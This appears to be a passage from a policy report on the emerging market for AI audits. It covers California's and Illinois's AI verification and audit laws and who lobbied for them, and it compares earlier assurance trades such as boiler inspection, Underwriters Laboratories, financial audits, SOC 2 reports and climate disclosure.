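Among the early opponents, technology trade associations objected to a separate Californian system, while consumer lawyers and advocacy groups objected mainly to the legal protection. By July 2026, after McNerney had dropped the protection, the committee's list of opponents contained only business groups. By the final vote, the Senate's analysis listed three supporters (Anthropic, Fathom and the advocacy group Encode) and one opponent, the Business Software Alliance. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and no senator voted against the final version.

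That analysis named McNerney as the bill's source. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* still called Fathom the sponsor, as did the Assembly's analysis. Fathom clearly stayed involved to the end, but that does not show how much of the final wording it wrote or wanted.

### The register of auditors

AB 1405, the companion law that creates California's register of AI auditors, had less connection to assurance firms. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sponsored it herself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists three supporters, all advocacy groups. One of them, TechEquity Action, had opposed SB 813 because of its legal protection for developers, but supported AB 1405 partly because it would create a new profession and high-quality jobs. Groups that don't sell audits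 may therefore also want an audit industry to grow.

Legislators also openly wanted the assurance industry to grow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) expected the bill to "help promote this burgeoning industry". As evidence of demand, it cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91 percent of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure that companies use AI ethically. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, sells audits, so an assurance provider influenced the debate through its research without having to take a position on the bill.

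AB 1405 passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee shelved it that August, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state had estimated the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Bauer-Kahan and McNerney then worked together, and Governor Newsom signed both bills on September 9, 2026.

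The register could favour large firms. The 2025 bill let the state charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors split annual costs of $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000. That is 5 percent of revenue for a specialist with sales of $1 million, but 0.005 percent for an accounting firm with sales of $1 billion. The state may charge less or attract more auditors, and a fee is a normal way to pay for a register, but a flat fee would still hurt the smallest firms most.

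The rules on auditors changing jobs seem to have loosened. Under the July 2025 version, an auditor could not take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The official digest of the enacted law, reproduced by CalMatters, mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. This change may make it easier to recruit from a small pool of experts, but it also lets an auditor apply for a job with a developer days after finishing a favourable report on it.

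### How accountants entered the bills

Accountants had no stated role in SB 813 until the summer of 2026. The June version reserved a seat on the commission for the president of the California Board of Accountancy, the state body that licenses and disciplines accountants. In July, McNerney agreed to give the seat instead to an accountant who represented the profession and had experience with assurance work on AI and other technology.

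The change gave a regulator's seat to an accountant, who might have worked for a firm that would be paid to apply the commission's standards. No other kind of AI auditor had a reserved seat, although companies that develop or use AI had two. Still, a commission on auditing needed somebody with auditing experience, and the other six members could have outvoted the accountant.

Other July amendments also helped accountants. They required the commission to consult accountants where appropriate and to follow existing professional audit standards as far as practicable. They also defined the lower tier of standards partly by the design and implementation of a company's "internal controls", a common accounting term. The Assembly committee attributed the changes to feedback from stakeholders, whom it did not name.

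The California Board of Accountancy's legislative committee also discussed concerns about how the state would oversee AI auditors who are not certified accountants, according to Starbridge's *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting*. The worry that unlicensed people might do similar work under weaker rules is reasonable, but an accountant who wanted fewer competitors would probably raise it too.

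Accountants then lost their seat when McNerney removed the commission, and two days later he deleted the reference to consulting them. But the enacted law still defines a covered audit as a check of internal controls, processes or systems, and directs the state to follow existing audit standards where practicable. AB 1405 also exempts qualifying accountants from some of its requirements. Accounting firms therefore have several advantages, even though SB 813 no longer mentions their profession.

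In its letter supporting SB 813, Anthropic distinguished audits, which check a company's controls, from the work of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which have the expertise to assess the models themselves. If California follows this distinction, accountants could do most of the compliance audits while specialist evaluators test models as IVOs. But the state doesn't require anyone to buy either service, so any competition for guaranteed work will take place in Illinois.

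### Who might win the Illinois work

Much of the Illinois audit suits the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, list conflicts of interest and have the lead auditor sign the report.

A large accounting firm could lead the audit and hire specialists in frontier safety for the technical parts, much as Brundage has suggested. If seven developers each paid $10 million a year and the specialists received 30 percent, the specialists would share $21 million a year and the accounting firms $49 million. A specialist could also lead the audit and hire accountants, but it would need to convince the developer that it could meet the Act's auditing standards.

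Because the developer pays for the audit, METR and AVERI could not compete for the work under their current funding rules, and FAR.AI could take very little of it. The work may therefore go to firms with looser funding rules.

This makes AVERI's endorsement of the Act look less self-interested. The Act advances AVERI's mission and probably makes fundraising easier, but it brings AVERI no fees. AIUC, which donates to AVERI, has more to gain if audits become normal, although the Illinois Act does not require anyone to buy its certificate.

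### The developers' influence

Developers also had interests in both states. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois Act before the governor signed it. The Act requires them to pay for audits, but it holds them mainly to safety frameworks they write themselves. They may have supported it because they believe in outside checks, because they expected a stricter law otherwise, or both.

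In California, developers got a firmer role than assessors. SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups to help identify standards for IVOs and write the criteria for designating them. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, according to the text on GovBuddy. Assurance firms may take part, but SB 813 guarantees them only consultation "as appropriate". TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained in 2025 that the bill left industry out.

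Engineers who build frontier models can tell the state which tests are practical, but they may prefer tests that their employers' models already pass. Requiring engineers from rival companies should help a little, because an engineer from one company may object to a rule that favours another. They are less likely to object to a rule that all their companies can easily meet.

### Standards that providers write

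Assurance firms can also influence the rules by writing standards that governments later adopt. SB 813 requires the state to consider standards published by AI auditors when it decides who may become an IVO, so parts of AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum wrote, could end up in the official criteria.

The forum's members would then have a head start, because they would already be able to follow rules that their competitors still had to learn. But AEF-1 also restricts its authors, and someone with nothing to sell could well have written many of the same rules. SB 813 itself bans payment that depends on the result.

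AIUC has a more direct interest in its standard, AIUC-1, because its certificates and insurance depend on it. If a government required AIUC-1 by name, AIUC would gain customers whether or not its tests were the best available. A government could avoid this by stating what a test must achieve and accepting any standard that meets the requirement.

Britain will face a similar choice when DSIT's consortium drafts a code of ethics and a skills framework. The consortium needs advice from people who do the work, but they might favour backgrounds like their own because they sincerely regard them as useful. An accountant might want the framework to give a lot of weight to an accounting qualification, while a specialist might want it to give more weight to years spent testing models.

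Trade associations want California to rely on international bodies such as ISO instead, which would spare companies from following different rules in each state. Commercial interests would remain, because large technology companies and certifiers can afford to send staff to ISO committees for years, while a small audit firm or consumer group may struggle to send anyone.

### Whether the final laws favoured their backers

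Fathom got much less than it first asked for. The 2025 bill would have let it apply for authority to sell certificates that protected developers from most lawsuits. Under the enacted law, it could apply to become an IVO and charge for its work, but no company has to hire it, and an audit helps a defendant only modestly in court. If Fathom tried to capture California's rules, it mostly failed. The public record does not show whether it still wants to become an assessor.

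People outside the industry also supported the basic idea of qualifying auditors. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended independent audits and said that setting guidelines would likely include creating certifications for auditors. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the governor's expert panel on AI recommended independent evaluations. A neutral drafter might therefore also have included a register and an approval process for assessors, but would have had less reason to leave out a limit on income from a single client or a waiting period before auditors join a company they have audited.

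Those omissions help developers as well as assessors, because a developer has more influence over an auditor who depends on its fees or hopes to work for it. The developers' largest gain was that California did not require them to buy an audit. Those who wanted compulsory checks have the most reason to be disappointed, although they kept injured people's right to sue.

It is much harder to establish who caused each change. The published versions give the date of every amendment but rarely name the person who asked for it. California's lobbying reports disclose which bills an organisation lobbied on and how much it spent, but not what wording it wanted. The payment clause of August 26 helped assurance firms, but a legislator worried about a shortage of assessors could have written it without prompting.

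The committee analyses also do not name Fathom's donors, so they do not show whether it received money from developers, assurance firms or investors who would gain from the bill. The conflict-of-interest rules that McNerney accepted in 2025 would have required designated organisations to report on their donors. Under the enacted law, an IVO's yearly report has to describe only those changes in funding that bear on its independence. If Fathom became an IVO, the public might not get a full list of its donors unless the state asked for one.

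The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria for IVOs. Those criteria could matter more to the industry than anything in the statute. A requirement to carry $50 million of liability insurance would probably exclude most specialists, while a requirement for several years' experience testing frontier models would exclude most accountants.

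## What became of earlier assurance markets that formed before binding rules

Steam boiler inspectors, electrical testing laboratories and accountants built their trades before a general law required anyone to hire them, and many of them prospered. The firms that prepared for climate reporting laws have had a much harder time, because governments shelved, delayed or scaled back the laws they were counting on. The older trades had other sources of demand. Insurers wanted safe boilers because they would have to pay for the damage from an explosion, and investors wanted honest accounts because they might lose their savings.

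### Steam boilers

On January 28, 1865, a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the German state of Baden, killing its attendant and seriously injuring four men. An inspector could have found the crack that caused the explosion. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but Baden had no inspections. In January 1866, 22 Baden businessmen founded a society to inspect and insure steam boilers, according to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history.

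This society became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie offer it as a model for AI and urge the industry to create trusted assessors before the first disaster. But the founders in Mannheim were responding to a disaster, and few other boiler owners wanted to join at first. Membership grew only in 1868, after Baden's trade ministry issued a decree calling on every owner to join. The society could then afford its first engineer, Carl Isambert.

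Isambert found jammed safety valves and many other dangerous faults, and taught owners how to run their boilers. After a year, he reported that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. He was judging his own work, but owners elsewhere were impressed enough to copy the society, and Germany had twenty such associations within ten years. The inspectors decided for themselves what counted as safe until 1881, when they got binding principles for testing materials.

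By 1900, 28 associations employed 273 engineers to watch over 89,000 boilers, or about 326 per engineer, according to TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV* (2016). The history also reports more than 200 explosions and nearly 200 deaths in Germany between 1877 and 1890. TÜV NORD credits the associations with a rapid fall in accidents, but it is descended from them, and its history gives no count of explosions from before they started work.

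Around 1900, the German states began to hand their own inspection duties to the associations. This saved the states money and let companies keep officials off their premises. The law later gave the associations car inspections too, but when inspection every two years became compulsory in 1951, many owners ignored it. That changed in 1961, when cars had to carry a dated sticker on the rear number plate and an expired one meant a fine. New York City's law on hiring audits has no equivalent to the sticker, because outsiders cannot tell which employers are required to have an audit.

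The TÜV bodies had a good early record but failed in some later cases. One of them, TÜV Süd, inspected a Brazilian mining dam not long before it collapsed in 2019 and killed hundreds of people, according to DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained*.

In the United States, an insurer inspected the boilers. *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, the insurer's own account, reports that boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s. Businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. They believed insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections and would also guarantee that the inspections were good.

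Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the company's fiftieth anniversary, shows how this worked. In the early years, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid about $40 a year. By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of all premium income, far more than most insurers would spend on preventing claims. An insurer that spent less on inspections risked losing more in claims than it saved. In 1915, inspectors recorded 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. The owner paid for the inspections through the premium, but the insurer chose the inspector and paid if the inspector missed something.

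Voluntary inspection still missed many boilers. Hartford had only 2,500 in its care in 1869, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. In 1880, by Hartford's count, 170 boilers exploded across the country and killed 259 people (Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*). Railway locomotives were mostly uninsured and exploded often, sometimes while pulling passenger trains. According to Fitch, these explosions became noticeably less common after a federal regulator took control of the design and inspection of locomotive boilers.

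After a boiler explosion killed 58 people in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state set up a board to write boiler rules. The board published them in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code in 1915. Most states later wrote that code into law, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

These laws gave insurers a role in inspection. In New York, for example, a boiler is exempt from state inspection if an authorised insurer inspects it at least once a year, uses certified inspectors and files each report with the authorities (New York State's *Inspection by insurance companies*). Hartford now includes the legally required inspections in its equipment cover (HSB's *Engineering Inspection Services*). The mandate came some forty years after Hartford was founded, and by then the company didn't need it to survive.

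### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers had a similar interest in electricity. In 1893, an engineer named William Henry Merrill inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with two employees, $350 worth of equipment and modest support from two regional organisations of fire insurers (UL Research Institutes' *Our History*).

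Manufacturers also paid for tests from early on, according to a sponsored article in Scientific American. UL therefore had the same conflict of interest as an AI assessor that charges developers. But its other backers would have to pay for fires if it approved dangerous products, which gave it a reason to be strict. Companies had been selling electric irons for years before UL first listed one in 1926, a model with automatic temperature control. Most accounts of UL's early rigour draw on its own history, so its refusal to list earlier irons is more useful evidence than its reputation.

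The law gradually came to rely on this kind of testing. UL helped fire insurers develop building codes after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Much later, according to PASS National, an electrical safety group, the federal workplace safety agency required employers to use certain electrical equipment only if a nationally recognised laboratory had certified and listed it. The agency approves several competing laboratories, including UL. California could do the same for AI by designating several independent verification organisations instead of adopting one firm's test.

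UL took decades to move from private tests to a recognised place in federal rules, and it could wait that long because insurers supported it. UL Solutions, the commercial company that came out of the laboratory, is now taking an interest in AI too. One of its staff co-wrote the paper *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage and colleagues.

### Company audits

American investors sought audited accounts before Congress required them. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) draws on the surviving annual reports of 1,528 public companies, 56 percent of them listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of public companies with an auditor rose from under 30 percent in 1900 to about 80 percent by 1933, just before the federal audit requirement.

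The exchange may have caused part of the late rise, because in April 1932 it began asking companies that wanted a listing to commit to yearly audits. But the rate had already been climbing for decades. Companies whose reports survive may have been more open than the rest, so the true rate could be somewhat lower.

Managers had a selfish reason to pay for audits. Investors would be reluctant to buy shares in a company whose accounts they could not check, so an audit made it cheaper to raise money. Auditors had their reputations to protect, and one with dozens of clients could afford to lose one client's fees. Companies seem to have understood this, as Bourveau and colleagues found that they tended to choose auditors that had many clients and did not depend heavily on any of them. They also favoured auditors that knew their industry.

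The federal Securities Act of 1933 then required audited accounts when a company sold new securities, and let investors sue a negligent auditor even if they had no contract with it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which soon required yearly audits of companies listed on exchanges. Congress considered using government auditors or licensing private ones, but leading auditors persuaded it that they already had the necessary expertise and independence.

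The requirement had a surprisingly small effect. After allowing for the long-running rise in audits, Bourveau and colleagues estimate that it added at most 8 percentage points to the audit rate. They found that companies forced to hire an auditor saw no significant change in market value or ease of trading, compared with those that already had one. Audit statements became about 50 percent longer, but auditors took about as long as before to finish their work.

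Auditors also changed what they promised. They had often certified a company's financial position, but increasingly they gave a narrower opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted accounting principles. This shift accelerated in 1932, when a court case over a fraudulent company showed how much more investors expected from an audit than auditors meant to provide. The Illinois Act starts with a similarly narrow audit of whether a developer complied with the Act and followed its own framework.

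The law also did not end accounting fraud. The SEC left auditing standards to the profession until 1938, when a scandal at the drug company McKesson & Robbins led it to take more interest.

Other research is more favorable to the SEC. In *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, Zhao, Li and Xu found that companies with poor disclosure before 1934 later had a significantly larger fall in excess share price swings than companies with good disclosure. Their study covers compulsory disclosure in general, so it does not show that compulsory audits caused the fall. But it suggests that a mandate can matter most for companies that would not have disclosed voluntarily.

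The main difficulty in applying this history to frontier AI is that the public can't choose to avoid the risks from unaudited developers. An investor in 1933 could avoid the fifth of companies that had no auditor, but if four out of five frontier developers bought thorough audits, the public would still be exposed to whatever the fifth one built.

### Security reports required by contract

Before buying software, many businesses ask the supplier for a SOC 2 security report signed by an accounting firm, though no general law requires one. Similarly, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard use contracts to make shops and payment companies follow a common security standard, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards.

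The supplier pays for a SOC 2 report to win the customer's business. This has created a large market, including for software that collects evidence for the auditors. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts Vanta, which sells such software, at about $220 million in annual recurring revenue when it raised money in 2025. Its rival Drata had reached $98 million that January. Both companies are bigger than any known specialist in AI assurance, so AIUC has good commercial reasons to model its certificate on SOC 2.

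The quality is less encouraging. Delve, a start-up that had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, promised security certifications in days instead of months (Captain Compliance, *The Delve Scandal*). In March 2026, anonymous critics accused it of faking them. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions and sent customers to audit firms that signed without checking. Shnider (2026), in *Fraudulent GRC Allegations*, wrote that the alleged fabrications included notes of board meetings that never took place. Shnider works for Coalfire, an established assessor that competes for this kind of work.

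The critics had obtained 494 leaked reports. According to the consultancy Cyber Matters, all but one were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical mistakes, with the company's name changed. All 259 reports that covered a period, rather than a single date, said the client had suffered no security incidents.

Cyber Matters calls that record close to a miracle, but how unlikely it was depends on how common reportable incidents are. If each company had a 5 percent chance of one during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. If each had a 1 percent chance, which is possible for small start-ups under a strict definition of an incident, the chance that all had none would be about 7 percent. The identical mistakes are harder to explain by luck than the absence of incidents.

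Delve disputes the accusations and says its reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc. Templates could explain much of the shared wording, but not the conclusions that were allegedly written before a client had described its business.

Soon after the accusations became public, customers including Lovable and 11x announced moves to competitors, and Delve left the start-up programme Y Combinator. Customers who had relied on the reports had little chance of spotting the problem earlier, because someone reading one report cannot see that 492 others contain the same text. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certifications may be legally liable. Those companies had wanted a cheap, fast report, and few of their customers seem to have asked how the auditor produced it.

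Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, treats the affair as evidence of a weakness in the whole system, since a report can differ so much from what a supplier actually does. The case shows that a contractual requirement can create plenty of demand for a report but little for a careful check, though one start-up's alleged fraud cannot show how common bad reports are.

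### Climate disclosure

Firms that measure and check companies' carbon emissions are the closest parallel to today's AI assurance firms. They raised money and hired staff while governments in North America and Europe were writing rules that would require their services. In November 2022, start-ups, large technology companies and the four largest accounting firms were competing for contracts to help companies prepare for a rule the SEC had proposed (Axios, 2022).

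Investors had reason to expect demand for carbon measurement from both regulation and companies' own climate targets. Kelly (2023) wrote in *Watershed*, a profile of one of the start-ups, that corporations "may have no choice but to measure and report their carbon emissions". Over a third of the world's 2,000 largest companies had also published net-zero emissions targets and needed a way to measure their progress. Still, the start-ups designed products around the expected rules. Contrary Research, which also published the Watershed profile, reports that Persefoni offered its customers expert advice on the SEC's and California's requirements.

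#### How the rules shrank

In March 2024, the SEC adopted a rule that would have required listed companies to disclose climate risks and some of them to report their emissions, with outside attestation. The SEC suspended it a month later while a court considered legal challenges. In March 2025, under a new administration, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule, and that September the court put the case on hold until the SEC changed the rule or defended it again. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that the rule never took effect.

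On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal its whole climate disclosure rule, calling it "a dramatic overreach" of the agency's authority (Dewey (2026), *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*). Public comments closed on August 3, and at the end of that month the repeal was still only a proposal (Duman (2026), *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives*). The rule had formally been on the books for more than two years by then, but it had not led to any compulsory audits.

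The invented firm in the break-even example had enough cash for 45 months. If it had opened in November 2022 to serve the SEC's rule, its money would have run out in August 2026.

Managers of public pension funds still wanted the information and urged the SEC to keep its climate disclosure rule, because companies do not always provide such information otherwise (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). Investor demand had been enough to get most companies to buy financial audits by 1933, but the pension managers evidently doubted that it would be enough to get companies to disclose climate risks.

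The European Union kept its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects, but greatly reduced the number of customers it would create for assurance firms. The EU first delayed parts of the law. In December 2025, legislators agreed to exempt all but the largest companies and to drop a requirement to publish plans for moving to a low-carbon economy (Trellis (2025)). The changes took effect on March 18, 2026, and member states have until March 19, 2027 to adjust their national laws, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

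Firms that sold to mid-sized European companies therefore lost many of their expected customers, while those serving multinationals kept more of theirs, though each customer might now need less help.

#### What happened to the firms

The trade publication Sustainable Tech Partner reports that dozens of climate technology start-ups struggled to attract investors and customers in 2025, and that many investors hesitated after the federal government abandoned climate policies. Novisto, which makes sustainability software, still raised $27 million in May 2025, and less than a year later it bought a smaller company, Minimum.

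Many other firms merged or sold themselves. The same publication lists 18 deals between February 2025 and March 2026, mostly takeovers, but gives no prices. Plan A, a carbon accounting company in Berlin, had raised $37 million in two rounds and had about 1,500 customers, including BMW and Deutsche Bank. In December 2025 it sold itself to Diginex, which makes regulatory compliance software. Without a price, outsiders can't tell whether Plan A's investors made a profit, but its customer list suggests that it had a real business.

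The research firm Verdantix links the European takeovers directly to the change in the law, because the delay disrupted the growth that software firms had expected from compliance work. Position Green, a Nordic company, bought three firms in 2025, including Greenomy, which specialised in the EU's reporting rules. Large inspection companies also bought specialists. SGS, for example, acquired the French start-up Sami that November. An AI assurance firm that runs short of money might find a similar buyer, and its staff might then do AI audits inside a much larger certification business.

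Some companies gave up the product. Emitwise wound down its product line and moved its clients to Watershed. Diligent, which mainly sells governance and compliance software, sent its carbon accounting customers to Persefoni in return for a stake in that company (Knickle, *Change Continues In Sustainability Software Market With Diligent And Persefoni Partnership*). Others changed what they sold or how they described it. Normative, a carbon accounting firm, began offering to collect clients' data for them, a service that may suit mid-sized companies that can't afford a large consultancy (BriefGlance, *Normative Tackles Carbon Data Chaos with New Managed Service*). Persefoni now presents its work as part of compliance and risk management as well as sustainability.

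Buyers also cut jobs. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO cut 67 jobs from a sustainability team of about 400, according to a list of layoffs kept by Sustainable Tech Partner. These teams choose and use the software and outside assessors, so cutting them can reduce demand even where the law has not changed.

The carbon accounting industry still exists. In May 2026, the research firm IDC (2026) named seven specialists in the field, including Watershed, Persefoni and Normative. Knickle puts the combined market for carbon management and sustainability reporting software at $3 billion and says sales are growing at a double-digit rate. According to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, California still has its own climate reporting law, with its first emissions deadline in August 2026, and New York is preparing one. These state laws and demand from customers and investors have kept some of the work going.

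Forecasts were a poor guide throughout. Sustainable Tech Partner cites a forecast that the market for managing carbon footprints would grow from $13.8 billion in 2024 to $103.4 billion in 2034. The 2024 figure is more than four times Knickle's estimate for two overlapping types of software. The two estimates probably count different things, but a founder who planned around the larger one could have hired far too many people. The forecasts for AI assurance in Britain carry a similar risk.

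This episode offers little evidence about the quality of compulsory attestations, because no company ever had to file an emissions report under the SEC's rule.

#### Which AI firms are most exposed

AI firms that sell compliance software or audits to ordinary businesses would be the most exposed if legislators cut back rules again. Their expected customers come from broad laws such as the EU AI Act, whose high-risk duties the EU has already postponed, and Colorado's original AI law, which the state has replaced. When European legislators cut the climate directive, they exempted small and mid-sized companies and kept the duties for the largest ones. A similar compromise would remove few of the audits under the Illinois Act, because it covers only very large developers. Outright repeal or a federal override would be worse for frontier auditors, who have few smaller customers to fall back on.

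### How AI compares

Three features help explain why the older markets turned out so differently: whether insurers bore the loss from a bad check, whether outsiders could see failures, and whether there were many buyers.

| Market | Did insurers bear the loss? | Could outsiders see failures? | Were there many buyers? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes, for insured boilers | Yes, because boilers exploded | Yes, the owners of tens of thousands of boilers | Private inspection grew for decades, and the law then relied on it |
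| Underwriters Laboratories | Yes, fire insurers did | Usually, although fire can destroy the evidence | Yes, manufacturers of electrical goods | Building and workplace rules came to rely on such tests |
| Company audits | No, investors did | Yes, but often only when a company collapsed | Yes, most public companies | About 80 percent of companies had auditors before the mandate |
| SOC 2 reports | Only where someone held cyber insurance | Seldom, without a breach or a leak | Yes, thousands of software suppliers | A large market with doubtful quality among the cheapest reports |
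| Climate disclosure | No | Seldom, because a wrong figure causes no immediate accident | Yes, while governments planned broad rules | Mergers, closed products and reliance on the remaining laws |
| AI agents used by businesses | Partly, under the new AI policies | Often, because the business or its customers notice | Yes | Growing without a mandate |
| Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Only a small part | Rarely before a disaster | No, perhaps four to twelve developers | Compulsory audits begin in Illinois in 2028 |

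Insurers paid for boiler inspections and kept them rigorous. To copy them, an AI insurer would have to believe that an audit prevents a large share of claims. In the earlier example, the insurer charged $100,000, expected to pay $80,000 in claims and kept $20,000. If it also paid for the $30,000 audit and still kept $20,000, it would have $50,000 left for claims, so the audit and the repairs that followed would have to cut expected losses by 37.5 percent. That might be possible for a customer-service agent with a few obvious faults. Insurers have little incentive to pay for audits of catastrophic risks, however effective the audits are, because their policies would cover only a small part of the damage.

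Visible failures let people find out which boiler inspections worked. Germany had roughly 15 boiler explosions a year between 1877 and 1890, which gave engineers a steady supply of evidence. Nobody would accept learning from AI catastrophes that way, but near misses could partly replace that evidence. The boiler insurer Hartford counted every dangerous defect its inspectors found, whether or not the boiler exploded, and AI assessors could pool similar counts if developers let them publish the figures.

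An AI assessor also has a harder time than Isambert in checking what it is shown. A boiler inspector could climb inside and look for cracks. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an AI audit could offer. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer, but they say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Today's best practice reaches only the first, so a frontier AI auditor must trust the developer for much of its information.

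Business software has enough buyers to support competing assessors, but SOC 2 shows that competition can favour those who issue certificates fastest. Frontier AI auditors have too few potential clients. The accounting firms of the 1920s could protect their independence by serving many clients, which an auditor with only two or three frontier developers as clients cannot do. A small market does make supervision easier. Illinois officials could read every audit report they receive and compare them line by line, whereas nobody compared Delve's reports until after a leak.
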